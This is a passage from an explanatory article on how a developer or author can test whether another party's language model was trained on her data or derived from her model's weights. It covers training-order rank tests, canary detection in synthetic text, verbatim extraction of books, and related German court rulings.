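The test can also detect the order of the first pass after a developer reshuffles the same data and trains on it again. EleutherAI trained these Pythia models on 300 billion tokens from a deduplicated corpus of 207 billion, so they went through it about one and a half times, and the test still detected the first order in the finished models. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that had trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, but it needed 64 million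 tokens of queries. For a later version that had trained on a further 2.3 trillion, the test needed 256 million tokens to get below 10⁻⁴.

The researchers also trained a tiny model with about 3 million parameters for ten passes over 50,000 children's stories, reshuffling them each time. After training, they could generally detect the order of the last four or five passes, but they detected earlier orders less consistently. So if Alice trained for several passes, she should test the order of the most recent one first. Testing more than one order raises her chance of a false positive, which she can correct for by multiplying the lowest p-value by the number of orders she tried.

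### Using replies alone, and the cost

The test needs only a ranking of the examples, so rough estimates of their probabilities may be enough. Kuditipudi and colleagues took three million examples from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, gave the model the first 16 tokens of each, and checked how often the next token it generated matched the one in the example.

| Replies per example | Rank correlation with the true log probabilities | p-value |
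|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.00016 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.0000006 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.000006 |

With a single reply, the estimated probability can only be 0 or 1, which is useless for judging one text, but the errors largely average out over three million examples. The p-value was higher with 16 replies than with four, probably by chance, since the estimates were better with 16. Alice may do better to use extra requests to test new examples than to repeat old ones.

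This experiment used Alice's base model unchanged. Bob's service would probably run a fine-tuned chat model that needs instructions to return the next word, and the experiment does not show how much of the effect would remain with such a model.

Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that 64 million tokens are typically enough for a p-value below 0.001. They calculated the cost for eight million sequences of eight tokens, with a separate request for each token after the first. Each sequence requires 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 input tokens and 7 output tokens, so the whole test requires 224 million input tokens and 56 million output tokens. At OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini, $0.40 per million input tokens and $1.60 per million output tokens, the input and output cost $89.60 each, or $179.20 in total.

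The money is probably a smaller obstacle than the 56 million requests. At 100 requests per second, they would take six and a half days, and Bob might notice. The estimate also assumes that his service reveals the probability of Alice's token even when that token is unlikely. She can make better use of her requests by asking for the probabilities of the opening tokens of each training sequence, where Kuditipudi and colleagues found the strongest signal.

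### Why later examples leave stronger traces

Training on an example shifts the weights to make it more probable, and later examples push them in other directions. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a text once into the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The loss on that text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within about 25 steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the next 175. The loss on text that had not been inserted stayed near 2.74. Potts, one of the researchers behind the order test, compares the model to a palimpsest, a parchment that scribes scraped and reused, leaving the older writing faintly visible.

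The same thing happens to ordinary training data. Potts also shows the loss of one model on batches from five points in its training run. At step 80,000, the loss was lowest on the batch from step 75,000, followed by those from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. It was highest on the batch from step 100,000, which the model had not yet been trained on. A model trained on the data in a different order showed no such pattern.

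*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect more carefully in Pythia. Because a model improves on all text during training, the paper subtracted the model's improvement on held-out text from its improvement on the text it had trained on. If the average log-likelihood of a batch rises from −2.60 to −2.45 after training on it, while that of held-out text rises from −2.60 to −2.52, the estimate of memorisation is 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.07. Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, which fits the lower p-values that Kuditipudi and colleagues obtained for them. It also depended on the order of the data and on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

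Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, explain part of the forgetting through the training algorithm. AdamW, the usual method for updating a language model's weights, shrinks all the weights slightly at every step before adding the new update. The contribution of step i to the final weights is therefore proportional to

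cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ),

where η is the learning rate at each step, λ is the strength of the shrinking and T is the last step. If ηλ stays at 0.0001, an update keeps only 37% of its original size after another 10,000 steps. The real effect of early data fades even faster than this formula predicts, because an update that helped with a text when the weights were in one place may not help once they have moved.

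The formula also implies that the last examples need not leave the strongest trace. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which makes the final updates small. Bergsma and colleagues evaluated finished models on their own training batches and found that the loss was often lowest on batches from some way before the end. In one set of runs, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of the steps, and the models best retained the data from just before the drop.

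Correlation with position works best when the trend is steady, so a reversal near the end reduces the power of Alice's test somewhat, but it cannot cause a false positive. She could recover the lost power by replacing position with the retention that Bergsma and colleagues' method predicts for each step. The test would remain valid because the permutation argument holds for any statistic she chooses before looking at Bob's model.

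### Why early work on Pythia found no effect

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) expected their models to memorise later training data more, but concluded that order had little influence. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised only if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. The number of memorised sequences per batch closely followed a Poisson distribution, as expected of events that occur independently at a constant rate.

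Potts thinks the strict criterion hid the effect. A model that gets 31 of the 32 tokens right counts as having memorised nothing, and raising the log-likelihood of a text by a few hundredths of a nat per token seldom changes which token is most likely. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found further problems with exact reproduction. It lagged behind memorisation of individual tokens, and they could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences that earlier researchers had recorded as memorised, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers.

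Eichin and colleagues also found that updates from other data tended to weaken the memorisation of sequences that occurred more than five times in the corpus, but had little effect on rare memorised sequences. A sequence with many copies has no single position in the training order, which may be another reason counting reproduced sequences revealed no trend.

Biderman and several new co-authors have since accepted the original hypothesis, crediting both Lesci and colleagues and Kuditipudi and colleagues with confirming it through better methods (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). They caution that recency is only part of the explanation, citing evidence that models absorb new text most readily about 10–20% of the way through training.

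### Descent from a model, not use of a text

A small p-value is evidence that Bob started from Alice's weights, provided nobody reused her published order to train a separate model. It does not show that he trained on any of her documents himself. If he trained a model from scratch on the same documents, the test should find nothing, as it did for the Pythia model with a different random seed.

Tests that compare the behaviour of two models have trouble telling a copied model from a separately trained one, because similar training data makes models behave alike without giving them the same data order. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried an earlier method that measures how often two models give the same output. Two separately trained Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters agreed 80% of the time, but one of them agreed with its own fine-tuned derivative only 77% of the time. The method gave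 a p-value of about 0.00001 for the two separate models, which would have led Alice to accuse an innocent developer of copying her weights.

The order test is also of little use if Bob trained his model on replies from Alice's, a practice called distillation. Potts reports that pilot experiments found a signal only with enormous collections of replies, possibly as large as the original training data. A developer worried about distillation would do better to watermark her model's output.

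The test therefore suits a developer who released a model and kept a record of its training order. A novelist or newspaper has only the texts and does not know whether or when a model was trained on them. An author with a large collection can still use Oren and colleagues' approach if she arranged the collection in random order and it circulates as a single file.

Even a developer may struggle to convince others, because an outsider can check her result only if she discloses some of her training data, which many companies refuse to do for legal or commercial reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that she disclose only part of the order, such as the relative positions of the Wikipedia articles. The test remains valid on that subset but has less power because there are fewer examples. Publishing a seed before Bob's model appeared would reassure the outsider that she had not sorted the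 articles by their likelihood under his model.

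## Testing text that Bob has published without querying his model

If Bob keeps his model private and only publishes text, for example on social media, Alice has to work in the observational setting, where she can't prompt the model or see its probabilities. A person may also have edited the posts, and if the evidence is weak, she can't ask for more text.

A developer who suspects that Bob's text came from a derivative of her model can build models of her own and score the text with them. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose two tests that do this. Like their query test, both use the random order of her training data. They check whether Bob's text is independent of her training run, as human writing and text from unrelated models would be.

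### Counting overlaps with each batch

Models sometimes repeat phrases from their training data in unrelated contexts, and they repeat recently seen phrases more often. The overlap test looks for this tendency in three steps:

1. Alice divides her training data into batches, in the order in which her model saw them.
2. She counts how many runs of eight tokens in Bob's text also occur in each batch. If a run of eight has no match anywhere, she shortens it until it does.
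3. She computes Spearman's rank correlation between these counts and the positions of the batches, and converts it to a p-value as in the query test.

Suppose one of Bob's posts contains "down to the old harbour crane at dawn", and the phrase also occurs in batch 91,000. This one match is not evidence by itself. But if Bob's model descends from Alice's, his text should match later batches slightly more often over millions of tokens. Because Alice shuffled her data, the p-value remains valid even if Bob uses stock phrases or repeats himself.

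Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a searchable index of 18.75% of its first 100,000 batches. They generated text with the model as it stood at step 100,000, and then with later versions to imitate further training by Bob. These are the median p-values over ten trials:

| Further training steps | 1.28 million tokens of text | 6.4 million | 19.2 million |
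|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.00026 |
| 10,000 | 0.26 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| 20,000 | 0.30 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| 30,000 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.044 |
| 43,000 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

With 640,000 tokens from the unmodified model, the median was 0.30, not far from the 0.5 expected of innocent text. At 50 tokens per post, 1.28 million tokens is 25,600 posts and 6.4 million is 128,000. The researchers conclude that the test cannot catch someone who publishes short snippets. They suggest using it to estimate how much of a whole platform's text comes from Alice's model, although she would first have to work out how the correlation changes with that share.

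They also say that the test withstands a substantial amount of fine-tuning, because p-values still fell with more text after 30,000 further steps. That is a generous reading, since a median p-value of 0.044 from 19.2 million tokens is weak evidence, and after 43,000 steps there was almost none. The trials also reused one pool of generated text, so the medians are less certain than those from ten independent trials would be. The further training was mostly a second pass over the same corpus in a new order, which may affect the trace differently from fine-tuning on, say, conversations.

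The test also has less power when Bob samples at low temperatures, especially if the model writes without a prompt. Kuditipudi and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the text, since a thousand nearly identical posts contain little more evidence than one.

### Retraining the end of the run

Alice needs far less text if she can afford to repeat part of her training run. The retraining test works as follows:

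1. She goes back to a copy of her model saved shortly before the end of training.
2. From there, she trains several new copies on the remaining data, shuffled differently for each.
3. She computes the log-likelihood of Bob's text under her original model and under each retrained copy.
4. She subtracts the copies' average from the original's result and divides by the copies' standard deviation.

A high score means Bob's text fits the original order better than the alternatives. All the models trained on the same documents, so the subject of his text should not raise the score.

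The researchers ran most of their experiments on a model with about 3 million parameters, which they trained on 500,000 children's stories. Bob's text consisted of snippets of at most 32 tokens. When they retrained on only the last 2% of the stories, 320 tokens of Bob's text, or about ten snippets, were enough to give p-values below 0.001. The test worked across a range of temperatures and worked better on a larger model with about 24 million parameters.

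This test weakens quickly when Bob fine-tunes his model. One remedy is to fine-tune the original and all the copies on Bob's text before scoring it, so that they all adapt to his subject and style. This helped only with much more text. Even with 32,000 tokens, both versions of the test lost power once Bob had fine-tuned on 5,000 stories, 1% as many as Alice had used. Retraining a larger share of the run made the test more robust.

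The test can also miss Bob if he started from a version of the model saved before Alice's retraining begins, because his text would not depend on the order she reshuffled. Alice could falsely accuse Bob if the copies differ from the original in anything besides order. For example, if she retrains on newer hardware or with different software, the original might predict all text slightly better or worse than the copies. She could guard against this by also retraining in the original order on the new system and comparing the copies with that model instead.

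### What two retrained copies can prove

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the retraining test on larger models using OLMo 2, whose final training stage AI2 had run three times on different shuffles of the same 50 billion tokens, about 1% of the pretraining data. They generated text with one of the three resulting models, treated that model as Alice's original, and used the other two as the retrained copies. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.006 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for the 7-billion-parameter model. In about a quarter of the trials, even a single 32-token snippet gave p-values of around 0.001 for the smaller model and 0.00001 for the larger one.

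These p-values are much too small. The researchers converted each score to a p-value as if it followed a normal curve, which would be reasonable if they knew the standard deviation well, but they estimated it from only two numbers, which can easily be close together by luck. Suppose the copies give Bob's text average log-likelihoods of −2.080 and −2.081, and the original gives −2.078. The standard deviation of the copies is 0.0007, so the original's score is 3.5 and the normal curve gives a p-value of 0.0002, even though all three results are within 0.003 nats of each other.

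The t-distribution allows for this uncertainty. If the null hypothesis is true and the results for the original and the k copies are independent draws from one bell curve, then

t = score / √(1 + 1/k)

follows a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With two copies there is only one degree of freedom. A score of 3 becomes t = 2.45, and the p-value is 0.12, compared with 0.001 under the normal curve. The same correction raises the OLMo 2 medians from 0.006 to about 0.15 and from 0.001 to about 0.12. Even the lower quartile for the larger model, which the researchers report as one in a million, becomes 0.08. A valid p-value of 0.001 would require a score of about 390.

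Alice could avoid assuming a bell curve by ranking the original among the copies, but with two copies the p-value could never be below 1/3. So although the OLMo 2 scores were often high, which is encouraging about the size of the effect, Alice could not base an accusation on any of them.

Kuditipudi and colleagues call their p-values approximate and say that using only two copies makes them volatile. They also checked the normal conversion on the tiny models, using text from a model they had trained from scratch with a different random seed. The p-values for this independent text were, if anything, too large. This supports the results on children's stories but doesn't justify using the normal curve with two copies of OLMo 2. If the check reused one original and one set of copies throughout, it also shows only how those models score independent text, whereas a valid p-value has to account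 for all the ways Alice might have shuffled her data.

More copies would solve the problem. With ten, a score of 3 gives a p-value of 0.009, but for OLMo 2 the retraining would take 500 billion tokens, about a tenth of the original pretraining. To reach 0.01 by ranking alone, Alice would need 99 copies, which would take about as many tokens as pretraining the model again.

### Finding canaries in synthetic text

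An author or publisher cannot repeat the training run, but she may have planted canaries in her corpus. Privacy researchers have studied whether one can detect such canaries from generated text alone. Their usual example is a hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records and releases only the synthetic records it generates.

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on short movie reviews or news articles. They created 1,000 canaries, put a random half of them into the training data 12 times each, and generated as many synthetic records as there were real ones. Their best attack counts pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text. It estimates the probability that word b follows word a as

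(number of times a b occurs + 1) / (number of times a occurs + V),

where V is the number of different words. Suppose "harbour" occurs 400 times, "harbour crane" occurs three times, and V is 20,000. The estimate is 4/20,400, four times what it would be if the pair never occurred. The attack multiplies these estimates over the whole canary and divides the result by its average over four other synthetic corpora, whose models had trained on different halves of the canaries.

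| Canary | AUC with the model's probabilities | AUC from synthetic text | Canaries found from synthetic text at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real review | 0.911 | 0.741 | 10.4% |
| Generated text among reviews | 0.999 | 0.620 | 4.2% |
| Real news article | 0.993 | 0.676 | 5.0% |
| Generated text among news | 0.996 | 0.654 | 4.9% |

Meeus and colleagues estimate that a canary must occur 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable from synthetic text as it is from the model's probabilities. Looking for synthetic records similar to the canary worked less well, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.60. The canary affects the synthetic text mostly by slightly changing how often words occur together. The canary that the attack identified most confidently was 296 characters long, and the longest string it shared with any synthetic record was 52 characters.

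Canaries that work well when Alice can query the model may therefore be a poor choice here. A string of random tokens is easy to detect in the model's probabilities, but the model almost never produces anything like it when someone asks for a movie review. In the experiments, the AUC from synthetic text fell towards 0.5 as the canaries became more random. Meeus and colleagues instead recommend canaries that start with ordinary text from the corpus and end with unusual text. The ordinary opening makes the model more likely to start producing text like the canary, and the unusual ending is easier to recognise.

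With 16 repetitions and the same overall perplexity, this design raised the AUC for movie reviews from 0.673 with fully generated canaries to 0.760 with canaries that start with 30 ordinary words. For news, the best AUC was 0.716 with 20 ordinary words, up from 0.692. The advantage disappears at the low false positive rates Alice needs. At a 1% false positive rate, the test found 6.9% of members in both datasets with the best mixed canaries, compared with 10.1% with real reviews and 8.9% with fully generated news canaries.

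Alice would also find the attack hard to copy, because she would need Bob's private data, his training procedure and his prompts to produce the four comparison corpora. But if she chose at random which canaries to plant, she can get a valid p-value without those corpora by scoring all the canaries against Bob's text and reshuffling the labels "planted" and "unplanted". At an AUC of 0.65, the sample-size formula for dataset inference gives about 90 canaries in each group. She would probably need more, because the comparison corpora raised the AUCs in the table.

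The amount and subject of Bob's text also matter. The synthetic movie reviews totaled about 685,000 words, all the same kind of text as the training data, and the word-pair attack worked better with more reviews. An account that posts about football would reveal much less about canaries in an archive of film criticism.

### Training a model on Bob's text

Counting word pairs misses influences spread over longer passages. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, replace the counts with a language model. They added 3,000 canaries, usually ten times each, to emails from the energy company Enron and fine-tuned Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, on the result. They then used the fine-tuned model to generate 100,000 synthetic emails and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma on those. A canary's score is its log-likelihood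 under this second model minus its log-likelihood under Gemma before fine-tuning.

This attack was much stronger than counting word pairs for every type of canary, and it needed only one synthetic corpus. The best canaries were emails that a model wrote at a very high temperature. They look almost random, but each token depends on the ones before it, and they were far easier to detect than truly random tokens. When Mitchell and colleagues used word-pair counts instead, canaries of the kind recommended in *The Canary's Echo* did better, so Alice should choose her canaries and her scoring method together. Direct access to the fine-tuned model still gave much stronger evidence than the synthetic corpus did.

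The experiment's setup also favoured the auditor. Ten copies of each canary made up 6.4% of the training data, and the fresh copy of Gemma was the same base model that had produced the emails. Alice may not know which model Bob started from.

### Matches that happen by chance

Without canaries, Alice might search Bob's text for rare details from her documents. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) show in *Phantoms and Disclosures* why she needs a comparison group. They fine-tuned a small Gemma model on a random half of a financial dataset filled with fictitious personal details, then searched 100,000 of the model's synthetic records for details belonging to only one person. They found 763, but 271 belonged to people in the half the model had not trained on. The model may have produced those 271 by following common formats, such as a familiar area code.

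If the model had learned nothing about individuals, each person's details would have been equally likely to come from either half, so about 382 of the 763 matches should have come from the training half, but 492 did. The paper's threshold for rejecting chance at the 5% level would be about 415 if every match belonged to a different person. Some people had several matches, which made the real threshold slightly higher, but 492 still exceeded it. When Amin and colleagues used a training method that limits what a model learns about any one record, they found 26 matches, 15 from the training half and 11 from the other, which is consistent with chance.

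Alice can use the same test if she published a random half of her exercises and kept the rest private. Comparing Bob's text with the published half alone would be misleading. Majhi and Bagchi found that an existing test for copying flagged 10 of 24 image generators that reproduced essentially nothing. A generator that favours typical images can produce images unusually close to a set it was never trained on.

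Even a clear difference between the two halves does not prove that Bob trained a model on Alice's text. If his posts closely paraphrase her articles, he may have just pasted the articles into a chatbot. In another experiment, Amin and colleagues asked Gemini to rewrite individual records without reusing whole sentences. For the most unusual comments from New York Times readers, they could distinguish the comments Gemini had rewritten from the others with an AUC of 0.93 by measuring how close each comment was in meaning to the nearest rewrite. Gemini had not been fine-tuned on any of the comments and had read the ones it rewrote only in its prompt.

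## Verbatim reproduction as evidence

Alice's case is much simpler if Bob's model writes out a long passage of her book word for word. The earlier tests measure small shifts in a score, so Alice needs held-out text, a random mark or a shuffled order to show what a model not trained on her book would have done. She needs no such comparison for a long copy, because such a model would almost never produce one. The few words of her novel that we scored at the start had a perplexity of 7.95. At that perplexity, a model has a chance of 7.95⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁵, of generating 50 particular tokens in a row. Even if the perplexity were only 2, the chance would be about 10⁻¹⁵.

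### Ranking a text among its alternatives

Zhang and colleagues doubt most other evidence of training but accept verbatim reproduction under certain conditions. They treat it as another rank test. Let P be the set of prompts Alice tries and U the set of texts, up to some length, that could plausibly follow them. She accuses Bob if his model ranks her text first in U for at least one prompt. If a model that had not trained on her text would find every text in U about equally likely, then

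false positive rate ≲ |P| / |U|.

Only one text can rank first for each prompt, so a model that was not trained on the text being tested has a chance of about 1 in |U| per prompt of ranking it first, where U is the set of plausible texts. If a 50-token passage had just two plausible choices at every token, U would contain 2⁵⁰ texts, or about 10¹⁵. With 1,000 prompts, the false positive rate would be about 10⁻¹².

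The passage has to be long and unpredictable to make U large. A model will continue "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" whatever it was trained on. The prompt must also not supply the answer, as it would if it asked the model to repeat a string. Zhang and colleagues contrast these cases with one in which ChatGPT was given the opening of a New York Times article about Russian bounties on coalition soldiers. ChatGPT continued with the article's actual text, although many other sentences could have followed the opening.

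Short prompts give more reliable evidence than long ones, because the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with length. If Alice searched through enough long prompts, she could eventually get a model that was never trained on her passage to write it. She should also make sure that web search is off, or Bob's service may copy the passage from her website.

The formula explains these conditions but does not give Alice a p-value. Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can measure the size of P or U in practice, and real continuations are far from equally likely. They rely on U being so much larger than P that the exact sizes don't matter.

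### How often a passage would appear

Most services choose tokens at random, so the same prompt may produce Alice's passage once and something else the next time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore measured the probability of an exact continuation, building on earlier work by Hayes and others. This probability, p, is the product of the continuation's token probabilities. If Alice sends the prompt n times, the chance that the passage appears at least once is

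1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a probability p = 0.001 of reproducing a passage on each request, a tester who makes 1,000 requests has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of seeing it at least once. She would need about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance. If she has access to token probabilities, she can calculate p directly.

Cooper and colleagues used a probability of 0.001 as their threshold for counting a passage as extracted. That is extremely high for 50 tokens, since it requires an average of about 87% per token. They also restricted the model's choice of each token to the 40 most likely, so a passage with any token outside those 40 had a probability of zero.

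To cover a whole book, they took a window of 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prompt and the other 50 as the target, then moved the window forward ten characters and repeated the calculation. *The Great Gatsby* produces about 27,000 windows, each of which could give a false positive. We can adapt Zhang and colleagues' bound to check how likely that is. At most 1,000 continuations of a prompt can each have a probability of at least 0.001, so the bound becomes 1,000|P|/|U|. With 27,000 prompts and 2⁵⁰ plausible continuations, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

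Cooper and colleagues also tested the threshold by running Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training cutoff. In one, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the only passages above the threshold were the copyright notice and popular quotations. In the other windows, of which there were about 62,000, every continuation had a probability below 10⁻¹⁵. They also tested Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. From Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it could reproduce only widely copied quotations, including some from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

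The quotations show why Alice should choose passages that appear only in her own work. Phi 4 had almost certainly been trained on the Obama quotation, but not on Coates's copy of it.

### Whole books in open-weight models

The main experiments covered 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers are known to have used. The table gives the share of each book that lies within at least one continuation above a given probability. All three models in the table had been trained on Books3.

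| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
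| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Each window begins with 50 tokens of the real text, so high coverage does not by itself mean that the model can write out the book from start to finish. But when Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, they recovered a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. The model had also memorised George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely.

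Cooper and colleagues then applied the test to models whose training data is secret. DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all gave probabilities above the threshold to passages unique to particular books. From this, they conclude that the developers very likely trained on at least parts of those books, though not necessarily on the copies in Books3.

Requiring an exact match underestimates what a model can reproduce. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes newer studies that look for nearly exact copies, including a January 2026 paper by Ahmed and others on extracting books from commercial models. Cooper and colleagues add that a passage with a probability near 0.001 of being reproduced exactly can often be recovered almost word for word in one attempt, if the program chooses tokens by a fixed rule instead of at random.

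### Completing a text after its removal

The argument from chance has a gap, because a model may have learned a passage from something other than an exact copy. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by retraining models:

1. They trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
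2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the cases in which it wrote the next 25 exactly. There were about 77,000 such cases for the smallest model and 176,000 for the largest.
3. They deleted these 50-token sequences wherever they occurred in the training data.
4. They trained new models from scratch on what was left and repeated the test.

The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. Liu and colleagues then tried stricter filters. The strictest deleted any 50-token stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence on the list, and the models trained on what remained still completed about 1% of the sequences.

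To find out why models still reproduced some deleted passages, Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for text resembling a random sample of them. Every passage in the sample had near-duplicates that the filter had missed. The passages left by the exact filter included famous quotations, while stricter filters left more patterns that a model can simply continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had composed an original passage that happened to match a deleted one.

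The 40% is a share of sequences that the first model had already completed, which are often text with many copies, so it is not a false positive rate for Alice. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 and found that many of the memorised sequences were software licences and other boilerplate, which are much more likely to have near-duplicates than a page from an obscure novel. The continuations were also only 25 tokens long, half the length Cooper and colleagues used.

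But the result limits what Alice can claim, because a model trained only on a lightly edited copy of her article might still reproduce her original exactly. She should claim only that the training data included her article or a near-verbatim copy of it.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models to complete new texts without ever showing them a long run of the original. They fine-tuned the models on up to 2,000 altered copies of a passage of about 250 tokens, such as an excerpt from a recent New York Times article. In some versions they replaced tokens at random, and in others they changed the case of letters. Even a model with 500 million parameters could reproduce one passage exactly after training on copies with every second token replaced. If Bob prepared his data this way, a search for shared phrases would find nothing, even though his model could reproduce Alice's text.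 So if Alice presents a verbatim copy and Bob replies that such a search found nothing, she should ask how he searched.

### Correcting for common phrases

Alice also needs to discount passages that are easy to predict. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a correction that needs no retraining. They call a continuation s memorised only if its probability after its own prefix p is high and the ratio

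P(s | p) / P(s)

is also high. To estimate P(s), they average the probability of s after 5,000 random prefixes from the training data. Suppose a model gives "John Doe" a probability of 0.02 after "The murder was committed by" and 0.005 on average after random text. The ratio is only 4, so the name is probably just common. If an obscure suspect's name also has a probability of 0.02 after those words but only 0.00001 on average, the ratio is 2,000.

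Tiwari and colleagues applied this test to Llama and OPT models. Of the sequences that would count as memorised by probability alone, 55% to 90% failed. The highest figure was for names only four tokens long, so it is weak evidence about long passages. But about 40% also failed in a set of 50-token continuations from sequences that each occurred just once in the training data.

The ratio is a rough guide. In an experiment with 50 sequences, it had a correlation of 0.71 with the effect of retraining a small model without each sequence. Tiwari and colleagues set the cut-off using examples that are easy to predict, which does not guarantee any particular false positive rate. They tested only base models, not chat models. To use the method, Alice would also need random prefixes that resemble Bob's training data.

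The correction also fails for text that is predictable only from its own prefix. "5 6 7 8" is almost certain after "1 2 3 4" but unlikely after random text, so the ratio of the two probabilities is very high even though a model can continue the count without having memorised it. Comparing against a reference model that had not trained on Alice's text would reveal this, because that model would continue the count too.

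### When the model does not reproduce the text

If Bob's model fails to reproduce Alice's book, she learns very little about whether it was trained on the book. *Sandman Slim* was in the training data of all three models in the table, but less than 0.4% of it could be extracted from any of them. A low average rate of memorisation across many books doesn't rule out training on hers either. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but nearly all of *1984*.

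The result also depends on the prompt. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three open models and searched each model's complete training data for the text it generated. When the prompt was the first 50 tokens of a training document, between 0.14% and 0.52% of replies were at least 50 tokens long and copied entirely from the training data. With ordinary sentences as prompts, the rate was at most 0.03%.

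If a member has a 0.5% chance of being reproduced in one attempt, a failed attempt lowers the odds that Bob trained on it by only 0.5%. A commercial service may also block long copies before they reach Alice, which makes a failure even less informative.

### Reproduced text in court

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) ruled on a chatbot's reproduction of song lyrics in GEMA v OpenAI. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Förster (2026), a law professor, the chatbot was told to act as an expert on lyrics and then simply asked for the words of a song. Its replies were identical or almost identical to the originals. The prompts did not contain the lyrics, so they met one of Zhang and colleagues' main conditions.

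According to a headnote to LG München I's judgment *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), comparing a work with a model's reply to a simple prompt can be enough to convince the court that the model memorised it. German civil procedure lets judges weigh evidence freely, so the plaintiff, GEMA, did not need a p-value. According to a summary by the accounting firm PwC, the court found the lyrics too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance.

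However, the court was not testing whether OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. According to PwC, it compared the replies with lyrics that were in the training data and concluded from the match that the model itself contained copies, which the court considered reproductions under copyright law. The case was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

The same court ruled against Suno, which makes an AI music generator, on July 31, 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains, nobody disputed that Suno had trained on the six songs at issue. Again, the reproductions served to show that the model had memorised the songs. The judgment, LG München I (2026), forbids Suno to copy five of the songs and the chorus of the sixth for training without GEMA's consent, and sets a fine of up to €250,000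 for each violation.

Courts elsewhere have not settled whether a model contains copies. Lemley and Cooper report that an English court decided in Getty Images v Stability AI that an image generator was not itself an infringing copy, and that American courts have yet to rule. In 2025, a federal court in New York allowed plaintiffs to proceed with claims that OpenAI's models had produced text substantially similar to their work. At that stage, a court decides only whether the allegations could support a claim, not whether the evidence proves it.

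Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these disputes, though he had no clients as of July 2026. Cooper and colleagues also point out that memorisation varies so much between books that evidence about one author's work may not help the other authors in a class action.

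## Choosing a test, running it and answering Bob's objections

Most audits start without a reproduced passage, so Alice has to choose a test before she knows what Bob's model will reveal. She can narrow the choice by answering five questions in order:

1. What is she accusing Bob of? If she thinks he built his model from hers, she needs a test based on her training order. If she thinks he trained on her text, she should decide now whether a near copy or a paraphrase would count.
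2. What does Bob's service return? Many of the tests need token probabilities for text that Alice supplies.
3. Did anyone make a random choice that could have affected Bob's model only through training, such as planting a string or shuffling a file? If so, she should build the test on that choice, because it gives her a false positive rate she can defend.
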